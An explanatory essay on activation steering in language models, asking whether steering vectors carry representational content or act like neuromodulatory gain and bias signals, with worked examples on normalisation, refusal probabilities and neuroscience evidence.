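# Regulatory signals and representational content in the steering of language models

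## Steering vectors and the question of what they carry

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. An experimenter chooses a layer and adds a fixed vector to its activations before the computation continues. Depending on the vector, the model writes more warmly, refuses requests it would otherwise have granted, or brings up weddings in an unrelated conversation.

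A steering vector might work by carrying representational content, meaning information about the particular input or about what the model is to say. It might instead act as a regulatory signal, which changes how the model processes any input, or which responses it favours, without describing the input. In the brain, neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine act as regulatory signals by changing how large numbers of neurons respond to their inputs. Such a signal can act as a bias, which is a constant push towards some response, or as a gain, which is a change in sensitivity. An experiment that finds a bias does not show that the signal also acts as a gain.

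### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, often of several thousand numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and with h for the stream at one position the whole layer comes to:

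h_mid = h + Attn(Norm(h)), then h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier components wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this decomposition. A steering vector adds one more term to the sum.

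Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head has two halves. The QK circuit decides where to look: it scores every position u that the head can see from the current position t, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit decides what the head copies from there. Writing x for the normalised stream, W for matrices of learned weights and d for the head's internal width:

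A_tu = softmax over u of (W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_u)/√d, and output at t = Σ_u A_tu W_O W_V x_u

The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function that in its simplest form replaces negative numbers with zero. The b terms, called biases, are constants that the layer adds regardless of the input.

Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters attention or the MLP. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the stream vector h by the root-mean-square of its entries and multiplies each channel by a learned scale g, so Norm(h) = g ⊙ h/rms(h). LayerNorm, an older variant, subtracts the average first. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because it is roughly a constant rescaling for a fixed input, whereas *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) keeps it in. Equations for steering should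 include it, because the added vector changes the length of h and therefore the number by which the model divides everything else in the stream.

### Adding, removing and averaging

Experimenters have two standard ways of editing the stream, which *Angular Steering* (2025) sets side by side. Activation addition computes

h' = h + αs

where s is the steering vector and α its strength. Directional ablation computes

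h' = h − (h·ŝ)ŝ

where ŝ is s rescaled to length one and h·ŝ is the amount of h that lies along it. If a direction really governs a behaviour, adding it should bring the behaviour on and removing it should suppress the behaviour, a pair of requirements that *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states explicitly.

The earliest steering vectors each represented a single sentence. For each target sentence, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used gradient descent to find a vector that, when inserted into a frozen model, made that exact sentence as probable as possible. What these vectors carried was therefore almost purely content. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), looking back on the work that coined the term, notes that its meaning has since changed and that people now mostly use steering vectors to push a model towards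 a concept or an attribute.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed the vector by subtraction instead of searching for it. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed another prompt. With a vector made from the word "weddings", GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector. A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used a dataset of contrasting pairs. The usual method today, called difference in means, takes the average activation on examples with the behaviour and subtracts the average on examples without it.

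The arithmetic is easy to follow in an imaginary model whose residual stream has only two numbers. In this example, two prompts produce the behaviour and two do not.

| Prompt | Behaviour | Activation h | Amount along ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| B | yes | (7, 7) | 9.8 |
| C | no | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| D | no | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

The averages are (5, 4) with the behaviour and (2, 0) without, so s = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes ŝ = (0.6, 0.8), and the last column follows from that. Two new prompts have activations (2, 1) and (−1, 7). Addition at α = 1 adds (3, 4) to both, moving them to (5, 5) and (2, 11). Ablation removes 2 units along ŝ from the first, which ends at (0.8, −0.6), and 5 units from the second, which ends at (−4, 3). The change made by ablation therefore depends on the input, but every input ends with nothing left along ŝ.

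Real models require the same calculation in thousands of dimensions, and the result depends a good deal on which activations are averaged. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the source of the activations and found substantially different steering. Methods differ in the source they use. For instance, Contrastive Activation Addition reads activations at the answer token, while *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reads them at the end of the prompt, because activations at an answer may be distributed differently.

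### The usual reading: a direction stands for a concept

Most work on steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Adding that direction to an activation h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly, and the component of h along it measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this to all concepts, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak version applies it only to some.

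The weak version has plenty of support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that other researchers had trained on Othello moves. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white stone was only 62–75% accurate, but a readout of whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%, because the model encoded stones relative to the player rather than by color. More recently, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) recovered 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as difference-in-means directions and changed the model's choices by steering along them, as reported in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026).

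The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis looks false. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example, which no single direction can capture. It is also somewhat unclear what the hypothesis is. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They classified a large share of the literature as assuming the hypothesis to justify methods such as steering, without testing it.

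Even where the hypothesis holds, it does not settle whether a direction carries content or regulates behaviour. A direction could fairly be labelled "formality" if it tracks whether the text so far is formal, or if it makes the model write formally. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, draw a similar distinction between concepts, which they treat as static properties such as truthfulness, and functions, which are dynamic ones such as seeking power or answering in Spanish. The same extraction methods work for both. Directions for truthfulness or refusal are harder to classify than the wedding vector, which plainly carries something about what to say, since the words whose probability it raised most were wedding words.

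### The rival reading: a direction sets a mode of operation

On the rival reading, some directions control how the model processes a task rather than represent anything in the input or the answer. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) provides a possible example. Its vector changed how often models called external tools, but in all five models, the activations at tool-calling steps did not align with the vector as they would if it were a stable concept direction. The paper suggests that the vector reflects the conditions under which a model defers to its context. This hypothesis was fitted to the results afterward, but it would make the vector a marker of the model's mode of processing rather than of a topic.

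Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a sharper test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They first built a case in which an edit clearly writes content. They trained models on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, and one hidden bit of that state depends on the order of the moves. The models wrote down the state after each move. The researchers then flipped the internal value of the hidden bit at one token and left the visible text unchanged. A model that computes from the stored bit should apply the next move to the altered state. The main model did so in 80% of test cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for comparable random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

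Shih and colleagues tested ordinary steering on two word tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They built a vector for each task by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples, then added it to prompts whose examples they had scrambled. The vectors recovered 54% and 82% of a reference effect, respectively, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on scrambled and correct prompts. When scaled down to that typical length, they did almost nothing. Replacing the activation at the layer where the vector was added with the model's own activation from the correct prompt did not help either.

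This counts against the simplest content story, in which steering produces the state the model would have reached by itself, but it does not establish the regulatory story. When the researchers changed which label went with which answer in a further test, part of the steering effect stayed with the old label, which looks more like a push towards particular words than a change of mode. They also studied only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering was strong there.

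A more basic obstacle to interpreting a steering vector that works is that other vectors can have the same effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding a vector s with strength α changes the output by approximately αJs, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the output to the activation. Adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to s leaves αJs unchanged, so to a first approximation infinitely many vectors have the same effect. In two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, they added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits and found negligible average differences in the text. The experiment supports a weaker claim than the theorem, because the random directions had length one, which is a small disturbance if the steering vector is much longer, and because two vectors also look equivalent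 if neither has much effect. Still, the algebra is sound for small edits, so behaviour alone cannot identify a unique direction for honesty.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sensibly distinguish between identifying a "control handle", which successful steering does, and showing that the model has an honesty variable that its own computation uses. The second claim needs further evidence, such as that the steering transfers to new kinds of prompt and affects only the behaviour in question.

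### Three senses of "global"

Descriptions of regulatory signals tend to call them global, and with steering vectors the word covers three separate claims.

One claim is that the same direction works for all prompts. A sentiment direction ŝ might be an example. Activations on happy reviews lie far along it, those on angry reviews do not, and it works for both films and restaurants. This doesn't favour regulation over representation, because a direction that represents a concept should also be shared across prompts.

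A much stronger claim is that the signal, measured as h·ŝ, has the same value on every prompt. A value that never varies with the input cannot carry information about it. The value along the sentiment direction does vary with the input, which is why it is useful as a readout.

The word can also describe the procedure, meaning that the vector is added at every token. Turner and colleagues added their vector at some positions, whereas the independently developed Inference-Time Intervention adds its vectors at all of them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* steers every position after the prompt but none within it, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) intervenes only on the prompt.

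Turner and colleagues compared their vectors to "virtual bias terms", and the comparison is apt, since the experimenter adds the same αs on every prompt. The model's own signal along that direction may still vary a great deal between prompts, which is easy to miss because difference in means averages over the variation. In the table above, prompts A and B both show the behaviour, with 2.6 and 9.8 units along ŝ. If both had been at (5, 4), with 6.2 units each, the steering vector would still have been (3, 4). The same vector can therefore come from a model whose signal varies widely or one whose signal is constant, and telling them apart requires measuring h·ŝ on each prompt in the unsteered model.

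What a steering vector carries affects which failures to expect when steering a model to make it safer. A vector that carries content can leak that content into unrelated replies. One that only adds a constant push towards refusal will probably cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. A vector that made the model more sensitive to harm could in principle avoid this problem. A test set may not distinguish these cases, even if the behaviour shifts as intended. Joshi and colleagues argue that safety-critical use requires asking why a method works and when it will stop working.

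## Gain, bias and content in neuromodulation theory

Most signalling in the cortex uses glutamate and GABA, which directly excite or inhibit the next neuron. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine mostly change how large those effects are. They come from small groups of cells deep in the brain that send fibres to almost every region. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) reports that the locus coeruleus, which supplies all of the cortex's noradrenaline, has about 16,000 neurons on each side of the human brain. So few cells probably can't represent a scene in detail, but they could change how the rest of the brain processes it.

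### Bias and gain in one equation

Suppose that a language model refuses a request with probability

p(refuse) = σ(gx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the model's internal evidence that the request is harmful, g is the gain and b is the bias. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Let x be −2 for a harmless request and +2 for a harmful one.

| Setting | p(refuse), harmless | p(refuse), harmful | gx + b for the two requests |
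|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: g = 1, b = 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −2 and 2 |
| More bias: g = 1, b = 3 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1 and 5 |
| More gain: g = 2, b = 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −4 and 4 |

Changing the gain widens the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, whereas adding a bias raises both rates. Either change makes the model refuse nearly every harmful request, but with the added bias it also refuses most harmless ones.

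The last column gives the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal gx + b. On this scale, the bias raises both requests by 3 and leaves the distance between them at 4, whereas the gain doubles the distance to 8. In probabilities, the same bias adds 61 percentage points to the refusal rate for the harmless request but only 11 for the harmful one, whose rate of 0.88 is already close to 1. Someone comparing percentages could therefore mistake a constant shift in log-odds for a change in sensitivity. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering in log-odds for related reasons. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the probability of a steered concept follows a sigmoid as the strength increases, as it would if the bias grew steadily.

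Gain and bias also differ in their effect on neutral inputs. At x = 0, the model refuses half the time at any gain, but a bias of 3 raises the refusal rate to 95%. Gain also has no effect on a zero input in the simplest learning model that *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks* (Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe, 2023) uses for mental effort. Its control signal g scales a weight w, giving an output of xw(1 + g), which is zero at x = 0 for any g.

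But bias can be safer than gain when a harmful request is disguised. If the disguise reduces the evidence to −1, the baseline model refuses the request 27% of the time. Doubling the gain lowers that to 12%, because gain amplifies the model's mistakes along with its correct judgements. Adding a bias of 3 instead raises it to 88%.

### Why gain helps a network more than a single neuron

*A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects* (Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen, 1990) uses an equation of the same form to describe a neuron's response to its total input. In the model, catecholamines, a family of chemicals that includes noradrenaline and dopamine, raise the gain. Experimenters had observed that these chemicals strengthen a neuron's responses to both excitatory and inhibitory inputs. Raising the gain reproduces this effect by making the sigmoid steeper, which increases the output for positive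 inputs and decreases it for negative ones.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proved that a steeper sigmoid does not make a neuron better at detecting a faint signal in noise. Suppose an observer reports a signal whenever the neuron's output exceeds some threshold. Raising the gain stretches the outputs but keeps them in the same order, so for any threshold on the new outputs, some threshold on the old ones gives exactly the same hits and false alarms.

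The benefit appears when a second noisy neuron receives the output of the first. Raising the first neuron's gain widens the gap between its average outputs for "signal" and "no signal" but doesn't change the noise that enters at the second neuron. Gain helps in the refusal example for much the same reason, because the randomness comes after the evidence, when the model samples its answer. A model that instead refused whenever p exceeded 0.5 would behave the same at g = 1 and g = 2.

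To connect this to behaviour, the researchers trained a small network on a standard attention test in which letters appear one at a time and the subject reports any letter that repeats the one before. When they raised the gain of the network's intermediate and output units from 1.0 to 1.1, misses fell from 13.0% to 6.6%, while false alarms rose only from 0.75% to 0.78%. In people who took the stimulant methylphenidate, misses had fallen from 11.7% to 5.5% and false alarms from 0.6% to 0.5%. The match at baseline is weak evidence, because the researchers had adjusted the noise and the threshold to obtain it. The nearly unchanged false-alarm rate is better evidence, because a bias towards responding would have raised false alarms as it reduced misses.

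Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also speculated about the drawbacks of high gain. It may make behaviour stereotyped, and it may wipe out a weak signal early in processing that would otherwise have grown and influenced the response.

*Structural Features of the Human Connectome*, a whole-brain model from 2021, still uses their simplification, representing noradrenaline as the slope of a sigmoid. The sigmoid's threshold matters too. In *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks*, a review from 2025, Grossberg describes how threshold and slope together determine how much a recurrent network suppresses as noise and how strongly it sharpens the contrast in what remains.

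### Timing, state and dose

Noradrenaline's effect depends on its pattern of release. Aston-Jones and Cohen distinguish two modes of the locus coeruleus. In the phasic mode, its neurons fire at a moderate background rate and burst briefly after events that matter to the task. In the tonic mode, the background rate is higher and the bursts weaken or disappear.

Much of the evidence comes from recordings in monkeys. In one task, the monkeys had to release a lever when they saw a target, such as a vertical bar, and keep holding it for a similar distractor. When they were performing well, the neurons burst about 100 milliseconds after a target appeared, some 200 milliseconds before the lever release, and hardly responded to distractors. After the experimenters swapped target and distractor, the bursts switched to the new target before the monkeys' behaviour had settled. In a two-choice task,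 the timing of the bursts was tied more closely to the monkeys' response than to the stimulus.

The bursts therefore seem to occur when the brain reaches a decision. Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that the noradrenaline then raises gain across the cortex, so that the decision quickly determines the response without further noisy processing.

A constantly high level has a different effect. In periods of high tonic activity, the monkeys made more false alarms, and an analysis of their errors showed that they were worse at telling targets from distractors and had a lower threshold for responding. The chemical that this theory treats as a gain signal was therefore also associated with a change in bias. Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that distractibility can be useful because it lets an animal abandon a task that is no longer rewarding and look for something better. A steering vector added at every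 token is more like this tonic release than like a burst at the moment of decision.

Performance on tasks that need focus follows an inverted U as the tonic activity of noradrenaline neurons rises. The animal is drowsy when activity is low, performs best when it is moderate and is distractible when it is high. Preliminary drug infusions suggest that these neurons help to cause the pattern. Clonidine, which lowers tonic activity, reduced the errors of one unusually distractible monkey. Pilocarpine, which raises it, impaired monkeys that had been performing without errors. These results fit an optimum in the middle and suggest that the right intervention depends on the animal's current state. Showing this directly would require giving the same drug at the same dose to both distractible and focused animals.

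Dopamine shows a similar curve in the prefrontal cortex, which holds information in working memory. *Dopamine Modulates Persistent Synaptic Activity and Enhances the Signal-to-Noise Ratio* reports that intermediate concentrations selectively strengthened a signal, whereas higher levels suppressed both signal and background activity. *A large-scale neural network model of the influence of neuromodulatory levels* simulated the two chemicals jointly. Working memory became very noisy when dopamine was low, or when either chemical was too high while the other was at its best level. The layer that produced the network's response filtered out some of this noise, so behaviour can appear less impaired than the underlying activity.

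### One chemical, different local effects

A chemical that reaches most of the brain can have different effects in different places, because each neuron responds through its own receptors. Noradrenaline, for example, often excites a cell through alpha-1 receptors and inhibits it through alpha-2 receptors. The mix of receptors varies between cortical areas, so the same chemical might amplify activity in some regions and suppress it in others. For this reason, *Amplification and Suppression of Distinct Brainwide Activity Patterns by Catecholamines* questions the uniform, brain-wide boost assumed in many gain models.

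Different receptors can also work together. In the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, noradrenaline strengthens one cell type's response to odours and makes a second type release more GABA, which reduces spontaneous firing. A computational model in *Noradrenergic and cholinergic modulation of olfactory bulb sensory processing* combines both effects to explain why rats given noradrenaline detected fainter odours.

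In single cells too, noradrenaline does more than change gain. *Neuroplasticity Regulation by Noradrenaline in Mammalian Brain* describes "gating", in which it lowers a cell's firing threshold, and "tuning", in which it suppresses a cell's responses to neighbouring stimuli. In the sigmoid, gating is a change in bias. Tuning narrows the range of stimuli the cell responds to, so it is a change in selectivity rather than in bias or gain.

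Similarly, every later component that reads from the steered position receives the steering vector, but each reads it through its own weights, which may pass it on strongly, remove it or reverse its sign. Adding the same vector everywhere therefore does not guarantee a uniform effect.

### Modulators that carry information

Another tradition treats neuromodulators as the settings of a learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of how valuable action a is in situation s. After receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it updates the estimate and chooses its next action by

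Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], and p(a) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the program predicted. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana et al., 2024) summarises an influential 2002 proposal by Kenji Doya, who matched dopamine to the prediction error and acetylcholine to the learning rate α. He matched serotonin to γ, which sets how much later rewards count, and noradrenaline to β, which sets how consistently the program picks the action with the highest estimate.

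With two actions, the choice rule becomes p = σ(β(Q₁ − Q₂)), so β is the gain in the refusal equation. It is also the inverse of the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. The learning rate has no counterpart in a steered model, because the model's weights stay fixed while it generates text.

Lee, Liebana and colleagues call the scheme potentially oversimplified, and their own use of it shows one reason: noradrenaline can correspond to more gain or less, depending on its pattern of release. Doya based his argument on phasic bursts, which accompany focused behaviour and would therefore raise β. The agent Lee, Liebana and colleagues built uses the tonic level instead, which rises when the environment has changed unexpectedly, and its β falls as that level rises.

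Dopamine is the clearest case of a modulator that carries specific information. In the standard theory, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward exceeds the prediction, stay at their baseline when it matches, and fire less when it falls short. The signal therefore carries information about how much better or worse each event was than expected. It is also regulatory, because it determines how much the animal learns. More recent findings complicate the theory, since dopamine neurons are diverse and some seem to be involved in movement and motivation.

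Noradrenaline and acetylcholine may also carry information. Peter Dayan and Angela Yu proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, such as the ordinary variation in London's temperature within a season, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, such as a reading outside the normal range for any season. A signal can regulate processing and carry information at once, so a steering vector could do both. It is more useful to ask what information the vector carries, and how specific that information is, than to ask which of the two it does.

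### The analogy in language models

*Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies gain modulation to language models, though for retraining rather than steering. It draws on a paper by Emilio Salinas and Peter Thier (2000), which describes neurons scaling the strength of their responses while keeping their selectivity for particular stimuli. For example, if a neuron fires 10 times a second for a vertical bar and twice a second for a horizontal one, doubling its responses gives 20 and 4, which preserves the ratio of five to one. Adding 8 to each response instead gives 18 and 10, a ratio of less than two to one.

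Their method, GAIN, multiplies existing weights by learned scale factors, so a weight matrix W becomes SW, where S is diagonal. The most popular alternative, LoRA, adds a new matrix to W. The researchers adapted five models, with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, to eight kinds of text, one after another. Afterwards, the models that used the fuller version of GAIN predicted the earlier kinds of text 7–13% better than before any adaptation, as measured by perplexity. The models that used LoRA predicted them 18–36% worse. However, in the researchers' comparison on the smallest model, LoRA had adapted more strongly to each new kind of text.

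The results are striking, but the explanation is weaker. Yao and colleagues prove that scaling keeps a layer's output within the space that the original weights span, whereas addition can take it outside. If the original matrix has full rank, however, that space is the entire residual stream, so the guarantee excludes no outputs. Their measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. The ten leading directions of the weights overlapped with the originals by 0.91 after GAIN and by 0.53 after LoRA. The experiment still provides little direct evidence about steering, because LoRA's addition to a layer's output depends on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for all inputs.

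Methods borrowed from neuromodulation can use both gain and bias. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) gives image-recognition networks a controller, which scales each neuron's weights and adds a constant to its output. Unlike ordinary steering, the controller recomputes both for every input, as a brain might.

Informal discussions usually compare steering to drugs. In *control vectors*, for instance, Willison recommends an early steering tutorial by Theia Vogel, "Representation Engineering: Mistral-7B on Acid". A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, instead likens weak steering of a person to an intrusive thought and strong steering to obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the discussion that followed, Fiora Starlight suggested drugs as another good analogy, because the strength of the vector corresponds to the dose, and a person on a drug can notice its effects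 and try to resist them.

Another commenter objected that drugs change the parameters of the brain's components but not the specific information the brain holds. No drug makes people bring up rabbits in every conversation or believe they have a particular name. On this view, a drug is more like a change in a model's sampling temperature or amount of reasoning. Starlight largely conceded the point about specific effects but defended the structural parallels, such as dose and unwanted changes in thinking.

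The objection holds for vectors that carry content, such as the wedding vector, which has no pharmacological equivalent. Doya's scheme also supports the commenter's alternative, because it matches noradrenaline to the inverse of the sampling temperature. The objection is weaker for a vector for a mood or for refusal, which might change behaviour across many topics without introducing a topic of its own.

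In a further exchange, one participant thought the brain's own chemical signals looked a lot like steering vectors. The reply was that a brain develops together with its chemicals and releases them in response to events, whereas there is no reason a model should work with a vector added from outside. This difference is serious but not complete, because a difference-in-means vector comes from the model's own activations. Later layers have probably received input in that direction before, though perhaps never at the strength an experimenter uses. For instance, the word-task vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were far longer than the natural difference.

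In a 2026 hackathon project, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two Qwen3 models a tool for dosing themselves with any of 40 steering vectors, including ones named after caffeine and LSD. In early runs, the models often took so much that they fell into repetitive loops and could no longer call the tool that cleared the effects. The researchers made the LSD vector by comparing stories with a narrator on LSD to stories with a neutral narrator, so it may carry a description of being on LSD, which is content, rather than anything that works as LSD does. The models also acted intoxicated in a placebo condition with no steering, so intoxicated-sounding replies are poor evidence of a drug-like mechanism.

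### Three tests for a steering vector

The biology suggests three tests, which need some care when applied to a language model.

The content test checks whether the signal describes the input. The experimenter measures h·ŝ on many prompts without steering. A constant value rules out content. If the value varies, the experimenter can check what it follows, as in the lever task. Noradrenaline bursts there distinguished targets from distractors, and when the experimenters swapped the two, the bursts followed the bar's role in the task rather than the bar itself. For refusal, one could compare requests on the same topic that the model treats differently with requests on different topics that it treats alike. A value that follows the topic is content, while one that follows the response is a better candidate for a regulatory signal. The result may also be mixed, as with dopamine.

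The gain test determines whether the signal shifts responses or multiplies them. It requires inputs with several levels of evidence, such as requests that people have rated from harmless to clearly harmful. The experimenter plots the log-odds of refusal against the ratings, with and without the vector. An added bias moves the whole line up, while an increase in gain makes it steeper. The test is circular if the ratings are based on the model's own refusals.

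*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of parallels between neuroscience and language models, describes useful controls for such a test. It expresses the vector's strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, so that doses are comparable across models. It also requires that a vector for a contrasting concept reverse the effect and that random vectors not produce it. However, the audit measures steering effects on neutral prompts, which can reveal a bias but not a gain.

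The dose test checks whether the effect depends on the model's current state and reverses at high doses. The choice of measure matters a lot because accuracy can trace an inverted U when only the bias changes. Suppose half the requests in the refusal example are harmful, and a response is correct if the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. Accuracy is 63% at b = −3, 88% at b = 0 and 63% again at b = 3. The same shift can therefore raise accuracy in a model that refuses too little and lower it in one that refuses too much, without changing sensitivity. By contrast, each equal increase in b raises the log-odds of refusal by the same amount. If the log-odds rise by different amounts in different states, or start to fall as the dose increases, a constant bias cannot be the whole explanation.

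Breakdown at high steering strength is weak evidence of regulation. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a test in which Gemma 3 models of several sizes were steered with the difference between "owl" and "hawk" and asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The larger models became incoherent before they ever answered "owl", even though the vector was about as close to pure content as a vector can be. A fall in refusals at high strength therefore counts as evidence of regulation only if the replies remain coherent and random vectors of the same length do not cause the same fall.

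## How adding a fixed vector rescales everything else

Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to bias terms, and the comparison is exact for the residual stream. But attention and the MLP receive a normalised copy of the stream, and normalisation divides the original activation and the added vector by the same number. Adding a vector usually makes that number larger, so steering pushes the model in one direction and also weakens whatever else the stream contains.

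### The arithmetic of normalisation

For a stream of D numbers, the root-mean-square by which RMSNorm divides h equals ‖h‖/√D, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The learned scale g is the same with and without steering, so the calculation can ignore it. A layer then reads √D·h/‖h‖ without steering, and with steering it reads

√D·(h + αs)/‖h + αs‖

If s is perpendicular to h, Pythagoras' theorem gives the sum a length of √(‖h‖² + α²‖s‖²). Steering therefore multiplies the original content by

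k = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²‖s‖²)

The table applies this to an activation of length 10. Its third column gives the length of the added vector's contribution after the sum is scaled back down to length 10.

| Added length α‖s‖ | Original content left (k) | Effective length of the vector | Angle the activation turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.0 | 6° |
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 27° |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 45° |
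| 20 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 63° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 84° |

A short vector is almost a pure bias, because adding a vector of length 1 shrinks the original content by only half a percent. Doubling the length of a short vector doubles the push but roughly quadruples this loss. For long vectors, the push levels off because its effective length can't exceed 10, and further increases mostly shrink the prompt's content.

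A real steering vector s may not be perpendicular to the activation h. The squared length of h + αs is ‖h‖² + 2α(h·s) + α²‖s‖², and for positive α the middle term is negative when s points partly against h. If h has length 10, αs has length 5, and their cosine is −0.5, the sum has length 8.7, and normalization then scales up content perpendicular to s by 15%. The same vector can therefore weaken the other content on one prompt and strengthen it on another.

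The factor k also changes with depth, because each layer adds its output to the stream, which tends to make the stream longer. Suppose a vector of length 20 is added where the stream has length 10, and later layers extend the original content to length 40 without reacting to the vector. Then k rises from 0.45 to 0.89. Steering at an early layer distorts more of the computation, even if the distortion has faded by the output.

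*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* shows mathematically that steering every position with an increasingly large α makes the output converge to what the normalised vector would produce alone, regardless of the prompt. The error on ordinary text should therefore level off, and it did in the paper's experiments.

This limit provides a crude test of whether a vector carries content. At a strength of 200, the ten likeliest next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" under a vector for joy, and "murderous" and "deadly" under a vector for evil. Both vectors evidently carry a topic. The vector for apathy is less clear, because the likeliest tokens included "okay" and "whatnot", words an apathetic speaker might use rather than words about apathy.

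### A push with a loss of gain

In the refusal example, suppose that the model reads both its evidence x and the push b from the same normalised activation. The probability of refusal becomes

p(refuse) = σ(k(x + b))

so the factor k shrinks the push along with the evidence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, use an equation of this form to describe what training does to a behaviour. It separates a change in threshold from a change in how strongly the model reads out an internal state. They conclude that training on rewards mostly changes how a model uses its existing internal states, while fine-tuning on examples tends to change the states themselves.

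Suppose a refusal vector of length 20 would raise the log-odds of refusal by 3 without normalisation. A pure bias of that size raised refusals of the harmless request from 12% to 73%, and of the harmful one from 88% to 99%. With normalisation and k = 0.45, they rise to only 61% and 90%. The model now refuses the harmless request most of the time but refuses the harmful one barely more often than before, because the distance between the two in log-odds has fallen from 4 to 1.8. A vector of length 5 with the same initial push would give 71% and 99%. A shorter vector should therefore preserve more of that distance than a longer one with the same initial push.

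This gain change corresponds poorly to the gain control that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues modelled, because catecholamines raise gain in their model, whereas a perpendicular vector can only lower it. The representations of the request's topic, its grammar and the evidence that it is harmful also all shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. By contrast, the GAIN method of Yao and colleagues applies a separate factor to each dimension of an activation, and noradrenaline can strengthen one kind of response while suppressing another.

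In attention the loss can be larger. The QK circuit multiplies two normalised activations, so steering every token multiplies the part of the score that comes from the original content by k². When the added vector has length 20, only a fifth of that part remains. The head then spreads its attention more evenly, unless the vector itself favours some positions.

A steering vector that flattens the line relating evidence to refusal may do so only because it is long, so the gain test needs a further control. The experimenter should compare the vector with a random one of the same length, which will usually flatten the line by a similar amount. A steering vector that makes the line steeper would be more interesting, since normalisation alone rarely has that effect.

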